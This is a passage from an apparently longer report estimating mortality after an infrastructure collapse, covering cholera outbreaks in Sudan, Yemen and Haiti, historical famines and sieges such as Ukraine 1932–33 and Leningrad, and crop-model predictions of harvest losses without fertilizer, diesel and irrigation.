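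In Khartoum, the link between electricity and disease is more direct. Doctors Without Borders' *Sudan* (2025) quotes the charity's medical coordinator in the city, who said water treatment stations had lost power after drone attacks in spring 2025 and could no longer supply clean water from the Nile. allAfrica's *Sudan* described an 11-day blackout during which residents drew water straight from the river, and reported 24 cholera deaths in one day. *Cholera spreads to all but one of Sudan's states* (2025), from the World Health Organization (WHO), put the peak in Khartoum State at up to 1,500 new cases a day. WHO called the surge "likely linked" to the attacks on power and water.

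But cholera had already been spreading in Sudan for about nine months, and fighting had closed many of Khartoum's clinics. The blackout therefore made an existing outbreak worse, though nobody has measured by how much. The toll for Khartoum State is also uncertain. ReliefWeb's *Evaluation and Lessons Learned* (2025) gives more than 16,000 cases and 239 deaths by 12 June. *Rethinking cholera response* (Ayyad, Izzoddeen and colleagues, 2026) places 27 per cent of Sudan's cases and nearly a fifth of its deaths in the state, which works out at about 22,500 cases and 400 deaths by the end of June.

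| Outbreak | Reported cases | Reported deaths | Case fatality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 1892 | about 17,000 | about 8,600 | 51% |
| Zimbabwe, 2008–09 | 95,531 | 4,282 | 4.5% |
| Yemen, 2016–18 | 1,103,683 | 2,385 | 0.22% |
| Khartoum State, to 12 June 2025 | over 16,000 | 239 | 1.5% |
| All Sudan, July 2024 to January 2026 | 124,418 | 3,573 | 2.9% |
| Sudan, from May to September 2026 | nearly 3,000 | 250 | about 8% |

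The Sudanese totals come from WHO's *Sudan declares an end to its cholera outbreak* (2026) and, for the new outbreak that began in West Kordofan in May, from *Sudan*, a press release by OCHA, the UN's humanitarian office. A case fatality rate of 8 per cent suggests that many patients did not get treatment in time, or that health workers did not record many of the milder cases.

### Suspected cases and uncounted deaths

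Most of the cases in the table are suspected, not confirmed. In Yemen, anyone who had passed three or more liquid stools within a day could count as a suspected case, though many other infections cause the same symptom. Clinics gave rapid tests to about 3 per cent of patients, and only 38 per cent of the tests were positive. The share was 72 per cent while the epidemic was growing and 28 per cent while it was shrinking. Applying each share to the patients from that phase gives about 430,000 true cases, which would raise the case fatality from 0.22 to about 0.56 per cent. This correction is rough because clinics did not test patients at random. The labels can also be misleading, as Ayyad and colleagues describe the same 83,245 Sudanese cases as "reported" in one place and "confirmed" in another.

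Missed deaths are a more serious problem, because people who die of cholera often die at home. The review *Risk factors for cholera mortality* found that 23 to 82 per cent of deaths occurred outside health facilities in most studies that recorded this, and 96 per cent in one study from Peru.

The best measurement of the missing deaths comes from Haiti, where cholera appeared in October 2010 after a century's absence. For *Mortality Rates during Cholera Epidemic, Haiti, 2010–2011*, Luquero, Rondy and colleagues (2016) surveyed more than 12,000 households in four areas about deaths. In the town of Gonaïves, they estimated 1,254 deaths from watery diarrhoea, while the official count was 132. They estimated 1,028 excess deaths from all causes, so relatives may have blamed cholera for some deaths that would have happened anyway. By either estimate, the official count missed more than five-sixths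 of the deaths. The four areas had unusually many cases, so the national count may have been more complete.

If Yemen undercounted deaths on the same scale, its true toll would be a little over 20,000. Cholera therefore probably killed less than 0.1 per cent of the population, even though the country was poor and at war, with broken waterworks and a million suspected cases. But Yemen had rehydration fluids and foreign medical teams, which a country in a wider collapse might not have.

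### A city of one million

If cholera reached a city of one million people and 5 per cent fell ill, there would be 50,000 patients. Camacho and colleagues considered scenarios in which surveillance detects half or a fifth of all infections. On those assumptions, the city would have 100,000 to 250,000 infections.

The toll is 500 if every patient gets fluids and 1 per cent die, and 25,000 if no one gets fluids and half die. But half is the upper limit, and it fits severe cases better than average ones. Clinics in Yemen graded about one patient in six as severely dehydrated. If the same proportion of this city's patients were severely dehydrated, and half of them died while everyone else recovered, the toll would be about 4,100.

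A survey in rural northern Haiti gives a more realistic rate for a population with little care. *Geographic Distribution and Mortality Risk Factors during the Cholera Outbreak* estimated 21,681 cases and 2,375 deaths among 173,903 people in six months. That means 12.5 per cent of the population fell ill, and 11 per cent of those cases died. Some of these patients reached a clinic, so case fatality without treatment would be higher.

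| Share who fall ill | Patients | Deaths at 1% (treated) | Deaths at 11% (little care) | Deaths at 50% (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 200 | 2,200 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 500 | 5,500 | 25,000 |
| 12.5% | 125,000 | 1,250 | 13,750 | 62,500 |

In the table's worst case, about 6 per cent of the city dies. Lemberg, now Lviv in Ukraine, lost a similar share in 1832, when 2,622 of its 45,000 people died. With 5 per cent ill and little care, the toll is 0.55 per cent, half the 1.1 per cent estimated earlier for Americans who depend on dialysis, insulin or powered equipment. Hunger could raise the toll considerably. The highest case fatality in the review of risk factors was 29 per cent, in a part of Mali that was also suffering famine in 1984.

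At 5,500 deaths per million, cholera would kill 5.5 million of every billion people living in cities like this one. It could therefore kill millions in a worldwide collapse, but these records contain no evidence that it could kill most people.

### Boiling, chlorine, wells and vaccines

Boiling kills all the germs discussed here and needs only a pot and a fire, but fuel can be hard to get, as it was in Baghdad in 1991. Household bleach needs no fuel, and a one-litre bottle can treat roughly 10,000 litres of clear water at the usual official dose of about two drops of plain bleach per litre. Bleach does weaken over several months in storage.

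Wells are not always a reliable substitute for treated water. In Zimbabwe, sewage from broken pipes contaminated some boreholes, according to *Cholera Outbreaks in Zimbabwe*. Many deep wells also need an electric pump. A hand-pumped well away from sewers and latrines is much safer, and people can also chlorinate its water. UNICEF (2025) reported supporting safe water for 2.5 million people in Sudan in the first half of the year by sending tankers, adding chlorine, keeping treatment plants running and building solar-powered water points. It did not estimate how many infections this prevented.

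Vaccination can be very fast if doses are available. Health workers in Khartoum State vaccinated more than 2.24 million people in ten days in June 2025, and by 11 July new cases had dropped to 10 or 11 a day. The drop can't be attributed to vaccination alone, because other measures were under way, including work to restore safe water, and epidemics also decline by themselves. The doses came from abroad, and a country cut off from outside help would have only the doses it had stored.

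The most important protection for rich countries is that cholera does not normally circulate there. Ayyad and colleagues count 47 countries where it is established, mainly in Africa and Asia. A blackout in Germany or the United States would spread germs already present, including those that cause dysentery and ordinary diarrhoea, and these would usually kill a smaller share of the people they infect than cholera does.

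*Meeting Cholera's Challenge to Haiti and the World* explains that cholera is likely to be most severe in a population that has never encountered it. In Haiti, where cholera had been absent, about 7 per cent of the first patients died. A rich country with broken sewers would be similarly exposed if a traveller brought the bacterium in.

Cholera can be kept out of a country without modern technology. It killed 53,293 people in England in 1849. When it reached Germany in 1892, the British government sent medical officers to inspect the ports, and England had no cases that year, 135 deaths in 1893 and none in 1894. *The Prevention of Cholera*, an 1896 article, credits the inspections, but England had also built sewers and improved its water since 1849. A collapse would disable those sewers and waterworks.

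### Thirst in desert cities

Thirst could kill large numbers of people only where even dirty water is out of reach, as in a desert city that depends on distant pumps or desalination. There it would kill much faster than disease. A person resting in the shade with nothing to drink can survive about two days at 49°C and perhaps five at 38°C. Cholera takes longer to kill large numbers because it has to spread from person to person. In the areas of Haiti that Luquero and colleagues surveyed, cholera had its greatest effect on deaths during the first six weeks.

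Homes contain more water than people may realise. A 200-litre hot-water tank holds enough for three people to drink four litres a day each for more than two weeks. But many flats have no tank, and in extreme heat an active adult may need ten litres a day. Researchers have no death records from a large desert city that ran completely dry, so any estimate of the toll would be a guess.

The water needed to prevent those deaths is easier to calculate. At four litres per person, a million people need 4,000 tonnes a day, or about 160 loads for a 25-tonne tanker. A neighbouring region with working systems could probably deliver that. If the whole country had lost power and fuel, most residents would have to leave for the nearest river or lake while they still had water to carry.

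## Histories of siege, blockade and confiscation

Hunger kills more slowly than thirst or cholera, but governments and armies have used it to kill many millions of people. The economics website VoxEU reports that famine, through hunger and the diseases it brings, killed at least as many people in the Second World War as died in the armed forces. Some wartime famines were by-products of fighting. In others, people in power took food away or kept it out, and continued while the victims died.

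### How long people live on too little food

A resting adult burns about 1,400 kilocalories a day and a normally active one about 2,400 (Tipton and Montgomery, 2025, *The physiology of survival*). With water but no food, people usually die within 40 to 60 days. *Providing health care in politically charged contexts*, a study of a hunger strike in Germany, gives an average of two to three months for someone of normal weight.

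The body's energy reserves shrink each day by that day's calorie shortfall. If a resting person survives 40 to 60 days without food, the usable reserve is about 56,000 to 84,000 kcal. The table uses this range for a resting person and for someone who burns 2,000 kcal a day because they have to fetch water and firewood.

| Food per day (kcal) | Days of survival, resting | Days of survival, burning 2,000 kcal |
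|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40–60 | 30–40 |
| 300 | 50–75 | 35–50 |
| 800 | 95–140 | 45–70 |
| 1,100 | 185–280 | 60–95 |
| 1,600 | No limit from energy alone | 140–210 |

These figures are probably too low for healthy adults in a long shortage, because a starving body shrinks and burns less energy. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* (Hemstreet and Weisz, 2024) describes an American experiment, begun in 1944, in which 36 male volunteers ate 1,600 to 1,800 kcal a day for 24 weeks. They lost about a quarter of their weight, and none died. The figures are too high for children, old people and anyone already thin or ill.

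In most famines, infection kills people before they reach these limits. Mokyr and Ó Gráda's *What do people die of during famines* describes how this happened in Ireland in the 1840s, when famine killed more than a million people. Severe hunger weakened people's immune systems, and spoiled or unfamiliar food damaged their guts. Many left home to look for food and spread typhus and typhoid along the roads. Others no longer had the strength to wash, clean or carry water.

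Ó Gráda (2010), in *Famines Past, Famine's Future*, names some exceptions, including Leningrad, the Warsaw ghetto and the western Netherlands in the 1940s, where most victims died of starvation rather than disease. He attributes this to better public health and medicine. A country with broken waterworks and no medicine would probably be more like Ireland, with people dying sooner than the table suggests.

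Some starved people die even after food arrives. If they suddenly eat a lot, phosphate and potassium in their blood can fall so far that the heart fails. Hemstreet and Weisz cite an estimate that nearly a quarter of the prisoners freed at Bergen-Belsen, a Nazi concentration camp, died within days, though many of them also had typhus or tuberculosis.

### Ukraine, 1932–33

By 1932 the Soviet government had forced most of Ukraine's peasants onto collective farms, and it took part of each harvest to feed the cities, build reserves and sell abroad. *Demographic Research*, published by Harvard's Ukrainian Research Institute, puts excess deaths in Ukraine from 1932 to 1934 at 3.9 million, or 13.3 per cent of the population. Nine in ten of these deaths occurred in 1933.

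Other estimates go as low as 2.6 million. Official records show a death rate of about 60 per 1,000 in 1933, against 18 in normal years, which would mean only about 1.3 million extra deaths. But registrars missed so many of the dead that demographers instead reconstructed births, deaths and migration between the 1926 and 1939 censuses, which produced the higher estimates.

The harvest was poor but did not make mass death unavoidable. *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024) uses formerly secret Soviet records to work out how much grain there was.

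| Ukraine after the 1932 harvest | Grain per person per day (kg) |
|---|---|
| What the villages actually kept | 0.50 |
| Level below which regions had famine in 1921–22 | 0.63 |
| Need, by generous Soviet guidelines | 0.78 |
| If Ukraine's grain had fed only Ukraine, cities included | 0.79 |
| If the state had taken nothing from the villages | 1.01 |

The margin between 0.79 and 0.78 is thin, since seed for the next crop and storage losses had to come out of the same grain. Ukraine would have had a hungry year even without confiscation. But the state took 4.2 million of the 9.1 million tonnes harvested, and the rest of the Soviet Union had enough grain to do without it.

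The Soviet state also used force to stop peasants from finding other food. When a village missed its quota, officials could seize other food as well as grain, and could ban deliveries of goods to the village. In January 1933 Moscow closed Ukraine's borders to stop peasants from leaving. The aid Moscow sent in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person a day.

Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to kill Ukrainians in particular. Nobody has found a written order for a famine, and some scholars blame bad weather and a policy that applied to every grain region. Markevich and colleagues found that deaths rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in a province and were not related to the size of the local harvest. They also found that the state took more grain from provinces with more Ukrainians, even where harvests were similar. This is good evidence that the policy was biased, but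 it doesn't establish what Stalin intended.

Famine killed about 16 per cent of Ukraine's rural people and 4 per cent of its city dwellers, according to HURI's *Direct Famine Losses in Ukraine by Region in 1932, per 1000*. Rural people died at a higher rate despite living beside the crop, because collective farms made the grain easy to find and take, and the state distributed it to the cities first.

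Rural people are therefore safer in a collapse only if they can keep what they grow. Even without a hostile AI, a government desperate to feed its cities might send soldiers to requisition grain, as the Soviet government did with no modern communications and little motor transport.

### The Hunger Plan

On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, senior Nazi officials agreed to feed the German army from Soviet farms and accepted that millions of people would starve. *Starvation Genocide and the Triumph of Raphael Lemkin* recounts that Herbert Backe of the food ministry developed this directive. The planners expected to cut off the northern cities from the grain-growing south and envisaged tens of millions of deaths, often put at 30 million.

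They killed far fewer than 30 million people. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines synthesis table* (2025) lists 3.3 million deaths among Soviet prisoners of war, 1 million in Leningrad and 4.1 million in occupied Ukraine, Belarus and western Russia. The total of 8.4 million includes people who died from forced labour and other violence.

Germany did not have enough troops to seal off every city and watch every road. Civilians walked to villages to trade clothes and tools for food, and a black market developed. The occupiers also found they needed workers. Moscow and Leningrad, the two largest cities, never fell.

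The death rate depended heavily on how tightly the Germans could confine people. If about 60 million civilians lived under occupation, 4.1 million deaths is about 7 per cent of them. Of the nearly six million Soviet soldiers Germany captured, more than half died, many in the first winter. Guards shot some, and cold and typhus killed many, but the prisoners also could not leave the camps to look for food.

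### Leningrad, 1941–44

Leningrad, now St Petersburg, is the closest precedent for a large modern city losing its food, power and heat together. German forces cut the land routes on 8 September 1941, and the siege lasted 872 days. During the first winter the city lost most of its electricity, and with it trams, heating and running water. The official ration for people without jobs fell to 460 kcal a day, but they received closer to 300, according to *The mothers have eaten unripe grapes*.

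The table of survival times gives 35 to 75 days at 300 kcal. Rations were lowest in late November and December, and deaths peaked in January and February, which fits that range. The first winter of the siege killed around half a million people, according to The History Reader's *Siege of Leningrad*.

Estimates of deaths over the whole siege of Leningrad run from 700,000 to about a million. EHNE, an online encyclopedia of European history, gives 800,000, while Bidlack's *The Leningrad Blockade, 1941-1944* (2012) puts the number close to one million. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* uses 700,000 but calls it almost certainly too low, and says no firm estimate exists. The range is 26 to 37 per cent of the roughly 2.7 million people in the city at the start.

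Even during the siege of Leningrad, some supplies arrived and some people got out. Lorries carried food across frozen Lake Ladoga, and boats took over in summer. About a million people left before or during the siege, which saved many of them and left more food for the rest. A city that nobody could supply or leave would have lost a larger share of its people.

Leningrad also kept a working government. Although police dealt with cannibalism and murders over ration cards, officials kept distributing rations and organising work. By mid-March 1942 more than 100,000 starving residents, mostly women, were cleaning the streets for several hours a day. Ó Gráda credits such public health work with preventing the epidemics that might have followed the spring thaw.

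### The Dutch winter of 1944–45

In September 1944 the Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to help the advancing Allies. Germany responded by banning food transport to the western Netherlands, whose big cities had used up their stocks by November, as *Cohort profile* describes. The cities also lost gas and electricity that autumn, and official rations eventually fell well below 1,000 kcal a day.

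About 20,000 of the roughly 4.5 million people in the affected region died, or 23,000 by the World Peace Foundation's figure. This was about 0.5 per cent of the population. Nine months later, the number of births was little more than half that of a year earlier, which shows how widespread hunger was among the survivors.

A city dweller who ate only the ration would probably not have survived the winter, so most people must have found other food. Many cycled or walked to farms to buy or barter for it. Germany partly lifted its ban so that boats could carry food, but ice later blocked the canals. Sweden sent flour, Allied aircraft dropped food in the last days of the war, and liberation came in May. Because farms still had food and outside help came within months, the Dutch figure is a poor guide to a collapse that lasts for years or also ruins the farms.

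### Biafra and Tigray

Biafra broke away from Nigeria in 1967, and the federal army surrounded it. Biafra's farmers grew yams and cassava, but much of its protein had come from other regions and from abroad. Children who still had some starchy food developed kwashiorkor, a form of severe malnutrition that causes swelling. Churches and the Red Cross flew in supplies at night. The two governments could not agree on a safer route, partly because each feared the other would gain a military advantage.

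Estimates of deaths in Biafra's 30-month war, mostly from hunger and disease, range from 500,000 to 3 million. Biafra had perhaps 13 million people at the start, so between 4 and 23 per cent of the population may have died. No reliable census or death registration exists to narrow the range, and both sides had reasons to distort the number.

For much of the war in Tigray (November 2020 to November 2022), Ethiopia's federal government cut off electricity, telephones and banking in the region, which had about six million people. Very little food or fuel got through the blockade. Most Tigrayans were farmers. Ethiopian and Eritrean soldiers burned or looted harvests and killed oxen, so many households lost both their stored food and the means to plough.

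Researchers at Ghent University estimated that 300,000 to 600,000 civilians in Tigray had died from violence, hunger and lack of medical care. Other estimates are much lower, and the Ethiopian government denied that it had used hunger as a weapon. No one has published a reliable separate count of deaths from hunger. Even the top of the Ghent range, which includes killings, is about 10 per cent of Tigray's population.

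### Gaza

On 22 August 2025 the IPC, a UN-backed body that grades hunger, found famine in the area around Gaza City. Israel had let no food into Gaza from early March to mid-May and had restricted deliveries afterwards. Israel rejected the finding and denied having a policy of starvation.

The IPC classifies an area as in famine only if at least one household in five faces an extreme lack of food, child malnutrition passes a set level, and at least 2 people in 10,000 die each day from hunger or from hunger combined with disease. At that rate, about 7 per cent of a population would die in a year.

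Nobody knows how many people hunger killed in Gaza. The health ministry had recorded about 460 deaths from malnutrition by the ceasefire of October 2025. At the IPC's minimum death rate for famine, an area of 900,000 people would have about 180 deaths a day, or nearly 9,000 in the seven weeks between the famine finding and the ceasefire. Critics argue that the gap between the two totals shows there was no famine.

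The death rate was the weakest part of the IPC's case because the analysts had to infer it from other evidence. The ministry's count doesn't settle the question either, since it may leave out malnourished children who die of infections.

By December 2025 the IPC no longer found famine anywhere in Gaza. Its analysis of July 2026 credited less fighting and more aid for the improvement, according to Arab News' *Food insecurity has improved in Gaza, but the gains are fragile* (2026), though most of the 2.1 million residents still did not have adequate food. The IPC expected 1.4 million people to face high levels of acute food insecurity through December, up from 1.2 million in the spring, as Hürriyet Daily News' *1.4 mln people in Gaza may face severe food insecurity by year's-end* reported. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Two-thirds of Gaza May Face Acute Hunger by Year-end Despite Improvements* (2026) attributed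 the danger to aid agencies running short of money. Israel disputed this analysis too, according to Halabi (2026), in *'Severe conditions in Gaza'?*

Gaza could recover from famine within months because food, lorries and working ports were close by, outside the territory.

### El Fasher

The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, besieged the city of El Fasher in western Sudan for more than 18 months. *Written Testimony* (Raymond, 2026) describes how the RSF began in early spring 2024 by burning the farming villages that fed the city. They later surrounded El Fasher with an earthen wall that trapped people trying to flee. The IPC found famine in the nearby Zamzam camp in August 2024 and in the city itself in 2025.

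The RSF captured El Fasher in October 2025 and massacred civilians. The UN counted at least 6,000 people killed in the first days. Raymond, who runs a Yale University laboratory that tracks atrocities by satellite, put the number at up to 60,000. His figure excludes people who had died of hunger or disease during the siege, and no reliable count of them exists.

A year later, aid groups found fewer than 70,000 people in El Fasher, which had more than a million before the war, according to an Amnesty International finding reported in EconoTimes' *Amnesty Says Aid Access Remains Limited in El Fasher* (2026). Most of the missing had fled, so the fall in population is a poor measure of how many died. A former resident who returned told Human Rights Watch that it looked as if a tsunami had hit the city.

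### Why famine deaths fell, and why they rose again

Alex de Waal, a famine scholar at the World Peace Foundation, calculated that famines killed an average of nearly a million people a year between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 100,000 a year after 1980. North Korea's famine in the 1990s was one of the few later ones as large as those of the earlier period. In *Mass Starvation* (2017), de Waal attributes much of the decline to politics. The great empires and totalitarian states that had caused many of the worst famines disappeared or changed, large wars became less common, and relief agencies got better at reaching the hungry.

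Ó Gráda gives more weight to economic growth, transport and medicine. He points out that China was one of the world's poorest countries during the famine of 1959 to 1961, the largest on record, which killed tens of millions of people. Mao's policies caused enormous harm, but a richer country would have had more to fall back on. In nineteenth-century Ireland and India, merchants imported food when prices rose, but ships and carts took months to deliver it. Cheap transport and fast communication have since made markets much better at moving food to where it is scarce.

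De Waal's explanation accounts better for the return of famine. Transport did not get worse after 2010, but combatants in Yemen, South Sudan, Tigray, Sudan and Gaza blocked or destroyed food, and foreign governments did little to stop them. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare and destroying the food, crops and water supplies they need to survive. In July 2026 the famine monitor FEWS NET expected up to 23 million people in Sudan to face acute food insecurity, according to Radio Dabanga's *FEWS NET* (2026).

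An infrastructure collapse would most affect the protections that Ó Gráda describes. Without power or fuel, a country's markets could become as slow as they were in the 1840s, while many times more people live in cities than did then.

### What soldiers did, and what distance could do

In each of the deadliest cases, armed people on the ground seized or destroyed food, stopped the hungry from leaving, and kept relief out. Far fewer people died where one of these controls was weak, as in the Netherlands.

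| Case | Deaths | Share of population | Could people leave? | Did food get in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet prisoners of war, 1941–45 | About 3.3 million | More than half | No | Very little |
| Leningrad, 1941–44 | 0.7–1 million | 26–37% | Some, mainly across the lake | Little at first, then more |
| Ukraine, 1932–34 | 2.6–3.9 million | 9–13% | Few after January 1933 | Very little |
| Biafra, 1967–70 | 0.5–3 million, disputed | 4–23% | Few | Some, by air |
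| Tigray, 2020–22 | Up to 0.6 million, disputed, killings included | Up to 10% | Few | Very little |
| Western Netherlands, 1944–45 | 20,000–23,000 | 0.5% | Yes, to nearby farms | Some |

No well-documented famine of the past two centuries has killed most of a country's people. Among these cases, only the prisoners, who were held behind barbed wire, lost more than half their number. This is strong evidence against assuming that a population will passively starve once deliveries stop.

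These histories are weaker evidence about a collapse larger than any of them. A blackout does not involve anyone searching barns or guarding roads, so people could still leave the cities. But if it covered a continent, it could keep relief out more completely than the German army did at Leningrad, and people who left might find no more food where they went.

Distance alone would not stop most city residents from reaching farmland. Someone who walks 15 kilometres a day can cover about 200 kilometres in two weeks, which is far enough from most cities and well within the time a healthy adult can live without food. The sick, the very old and small children could not walk that far. For everyone else, survival would depend on how much food the farms had and whether they could keep producing it without fuel, fertilizer and electricity.

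## Crop models and accounts of what food production needs

Farms that lost their fertilizer, fuel and electricity would still grow food, but less. Researchers have estimated the loss in two ways. Some have worked out how many people synthetic fertilizer feeds, and others have predicted harvests from the fertilizer, machinery and water that farmers use in different parts of the world.

### Nitrogen, diesel and water

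Plants need nitrogen to make protein, and a shortage often limits a field's yield. Air is 78 per cent nitrogen, but in a form that plants cannot use. Bacteria in the roots of beans, peas and clover convert some of it, and farmers once relied on those plants, manure and crop waste. These sources supply only about half the nitrogen that the world's crops now need, according to Smil (1999), a Canadian scholar of energy and food. Most of the rest comes from synthetic fertilizer. Factories make it by the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas, to produce ammonia. Crops still grow without this fertilizer, but they yield less.

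Diesel runs the tractors that plough and sow and the combine harvesters that bring in the grain. Ripe wheat left standing for weeks sheds its grain or rots, so a farm that runs out of fuel at harvest can lose its crop.

Irrigated land is about a fifth of the world's farmland but produces 40 per cent of its food, as Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues note in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023). Electric or diesel pumps deliver much of the irrigation water. Canals that carry river water downhill would keep working without electricity or fuel.

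### The half of humanity that synthetic nitrogen feeds

Smil (2002), in *Nitrogen and food production*, estimated that about 40 per cent of people depended on synthetic nitrogen. In the mid-1990s, it supplied 44 to 51 per cent of the nitrogen that crops received. Crops, eaten directly or fed to animals, supplied about 85 per cent of the nitrogen in people's food, and the rest came from pasture and fish. Multiplying the two shares gives 37 to 43 per cent.

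Smil made a separate estimate from the farming of 1900, when farmers used almost no manufactured fertilizer and fed 1.6 billion people from 850 million hectares. The same yields on the 1,500 million hectares farmed a century later would have fed about 2.9 billion people, or 3.2 billion with grazing and fishing. That was about half the world's population by then, and they would have needed an almost vegetarian diet. On the average diet of the 1990s, the same harvest would have fed only 2.4 billion.

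Erisman et al. (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, put the share at 44 per cent for 2000 and 48 per cent for 2008. They assumed that without the extra nitrogen, better seeds and methods would have raised productivity by only 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. Assuming a 50 per cent improvement instead, with the number of people fed rising in proportion, would lower the share for 2000 to about 30 per cent.

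Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) found that most published estimates put the share of the world's population fed by synthetic fertilizer between 40 and 50 per cent. For years since 2008, it multiplies the growing population by a fixed share of 48 per cent, so these figures are not new measurements. At today's population, that share is about four billion people.

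Estimates that four billion people depend on the Haber-Bosch process compare the real world with one that never had it. They are of little use for predicting what would happen in the months after losing it. Stored grain would still be available and fields would still contain some nitrogen from earlier years, so four billion people would not die if the fertilizer factories stopped.

Livestock eat about three-quarters of the nitrogen in the world's crops, according to TABLE (2024), a research group that studies food systems. Smil calculated that rich countries, which then used about 35 per cent of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, could cut their use by half or even two-thirds and still feed themselves adequately. *Self-fertilizing crops* reports that harvested crops take up only about 35 per cent of the fertilizer nitrogen that farmers apply.

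Densely populated poorer countries are less able to cut fertilizer use. Chinese farmers in the early twentieth century applied about 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare from waste and legumes, and each hectare fed about 5.5 people. By around 2000 they were applying nearly 200 kilograms of synthetic nitrogen, and each hectare fed more than 10. Manure could not replace synthetic fertilizer, because much of the nitrogen in manure today came from fertilizer spread on feed crops.

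### A model that removes every input

An infrastructure collapse would take away diesel, pesticides and pumped water as well as fertilizer. Moersdorf and colleagues, most of whom are affiliated with ALLFED, modelled the loss of all four. They divided the world's farmland into grid cells about nine kilometres across at the equator and collected yields for maize, rice, soybean and wheat, which together supply 57 per cent of the calories people eat. For each cell they added data on nitrogen (from fertilizer and manure), pesticides, irrigation, climate and soil. They had no detailed world map of farm machinery, so they inferred its use from a map of how farmers till the soil.

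They then fitted an equation of this form to four-fifths of the cells, separately for each crop, and tested it on the rest:

ln(expected yield) = a + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigated share + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

In effect, the equation compares places that have similar climates and soils but use different inputs. Because it predicts the logarithm of the yield, each lost input removes a percentage of the remaining yield. If losing irrigation cuts yield by 40 per cent and losing machinery cuts it by 30 per cent, losing both cuts it by 58 per cent, not 70.

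Irrigation had the largest effect on maize, with yields 40 per cent lower at the lowest level in the data than at the highest. Nitrogen had the largest effect on wheat, at 45 per cent. For soybean, whose roots host nitrogen-fixing bacteria, machinery mattered most, at 36 per cent.

The researchers used the fitted equation to predict yields in two phases. In phase 1, the first year, pumped irrigation stops and people slaughter most livestock, but tractors keep running on stored fuel and farmers share out the remaining fertilizer and pesticides. In phase 2, those stocks are gone, and oxen and people do the farm work.

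| Crop | Loss in phase 1 | Loss in phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Africa, where many farmers use few industrial inputs, loses about 26 per cent averaged over both phases. North America and Oceania lose about 30 per cent in phase 1 and almost 48 per cent in phase 2. In Europe and South America, the loss rises from about 25 per cent in phase 1 to 44 per cent in phase 2, and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75 per cent.

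ALLFED puts the loss of staple foods at up to 48 per cent. This matches the loss for wheat and maize, the two worst-hit crops, so it overstates the average loss. *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) gives a loss of up to 40 per cent from disrupted trade and inputs. The paper shares two authors with the crop model, so its similar figure is only weak confirmation.

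### How long fuel and fertilizer would last

The first-year losses depend on how much fuel and fertilizer is stored. Moersdorf and colleagues cite an estimate that 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent of diesel are stored above ground worldwide. Farms use about 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. At that rate, the diesel would last about 16 months if all of it went to farms.

This assumes that farms get all the diesel. The researchers set aside petrol for essential transport, but most heavy lorries burn diesel, as do ships and emergency generators. If farms got half the diesel, it would last them eight months. To get through a full year, they would need three-quarters of the world's stock, and it would have to reach the right places before planting and harvest.

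Fertilizer would run out much sooner. The researchers used a projected 2020 surplus of 14.5 million tonnes of nitrogen, which is 12 per cent of the annual use of 118.8 million tonnes, or about six weeks' worth at the average rate. They had no stock figures for pesticides and assumed a similar share.

A projected fertilizer surplus does not measure how much is in warehouses. Dealers and farmers hold far more fertilizer just before spring planting than just after it, so the date of a collapse could greatly affect the first harvest.

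The model probably underestimates how much the remaining fertilizer would help. In its equation, each extra kilogram of nitrogen raises the yield by the same percentage, so the last kilogram adds more grain than the first. In real fields, the first kilograms usually help most. A tenth of the normal amount, spread thinly, would therefore raise yields more than the model predicts, and its estimates of first-year wheat and maize losses may be somewhat too high.

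### How far to trust the predicted losses

The phase 2 losses are more likely too low than too high. The model assumes some transport continues, so farmers still receive supplies and food still reaches people. It also treats farms that lose their tractors like farms that never had them. Farmers who work without machinery today own hand tools and trained oxen and know how to use them. A wheat farmer in Kansas with 1,000 hectares and no diesel has none of these, and might harvest only a small part of the crop.

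The researchers also left out crop varieties because they had no adequate global data on them. Most maize farmers in industrial countries plant hybrids and buy new seed each year, because seed saved from a hybrid crop usually yields less. Losing the seed companies would therefore reduce harvests further. But farmers who buy the best seed also tend to use the most fertilizer, so the equation's estimate of fertilizer's effect probably includes some of the effect of better seed, and the totals may already include part of this loss.

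The model's fit is moderate, with a McFadden's rho-squared (higher is better) of 0.32 for soybean and 0.47 for maize. Statisticians conventionally call 0.2 to 0.4 an excellent fit, but a model with such a score can still make badly wrong predictions for a particular district. The model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides, which is hard to believe. It also predicts yields that are too high in the places where yields are lowest, so it may underestimate how far they could fall without inputs.

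The data are also old, with yields from around 2010 and an irrigation map from about 2005. Africa's figure is particularly uncertain because the researchers had to drop many African cells for lack of data on machinery and pesticides.

Other choices make the losses too high. Wherever the equation predicted a better harvest after the collapse, the researchers changed the gain to zero, which raises the average loss. In phase 2, the only nitrogen farmers add comes from the manure of draft cattle. With one animal per five hectares and 40 kilograms of nitrogen per animal a year, that is 8 kilograms per hectare a year, less than a sixth of what Chinese farmers added a century ago. People could also add human waste and plant more beans and clover, though it would take several seasons to build up the soil.

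An earlier study, which took pre-industrial yields from historical sources, estimated the loss at 60 per cent. Smil's figures for 1900 suggest a similar loss. Farmers then fed 1.9 people per hectare, 56 per cent fewer than the 4.3 that Erisman et al. estimated for 2008. They had worse seed than farmers have today but far more experience of working without machines. A lasting loss of 40 to 50 per cent is a reasonable central estimate, with 60 per cent as a plausible bad case.

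### Countries that import their food

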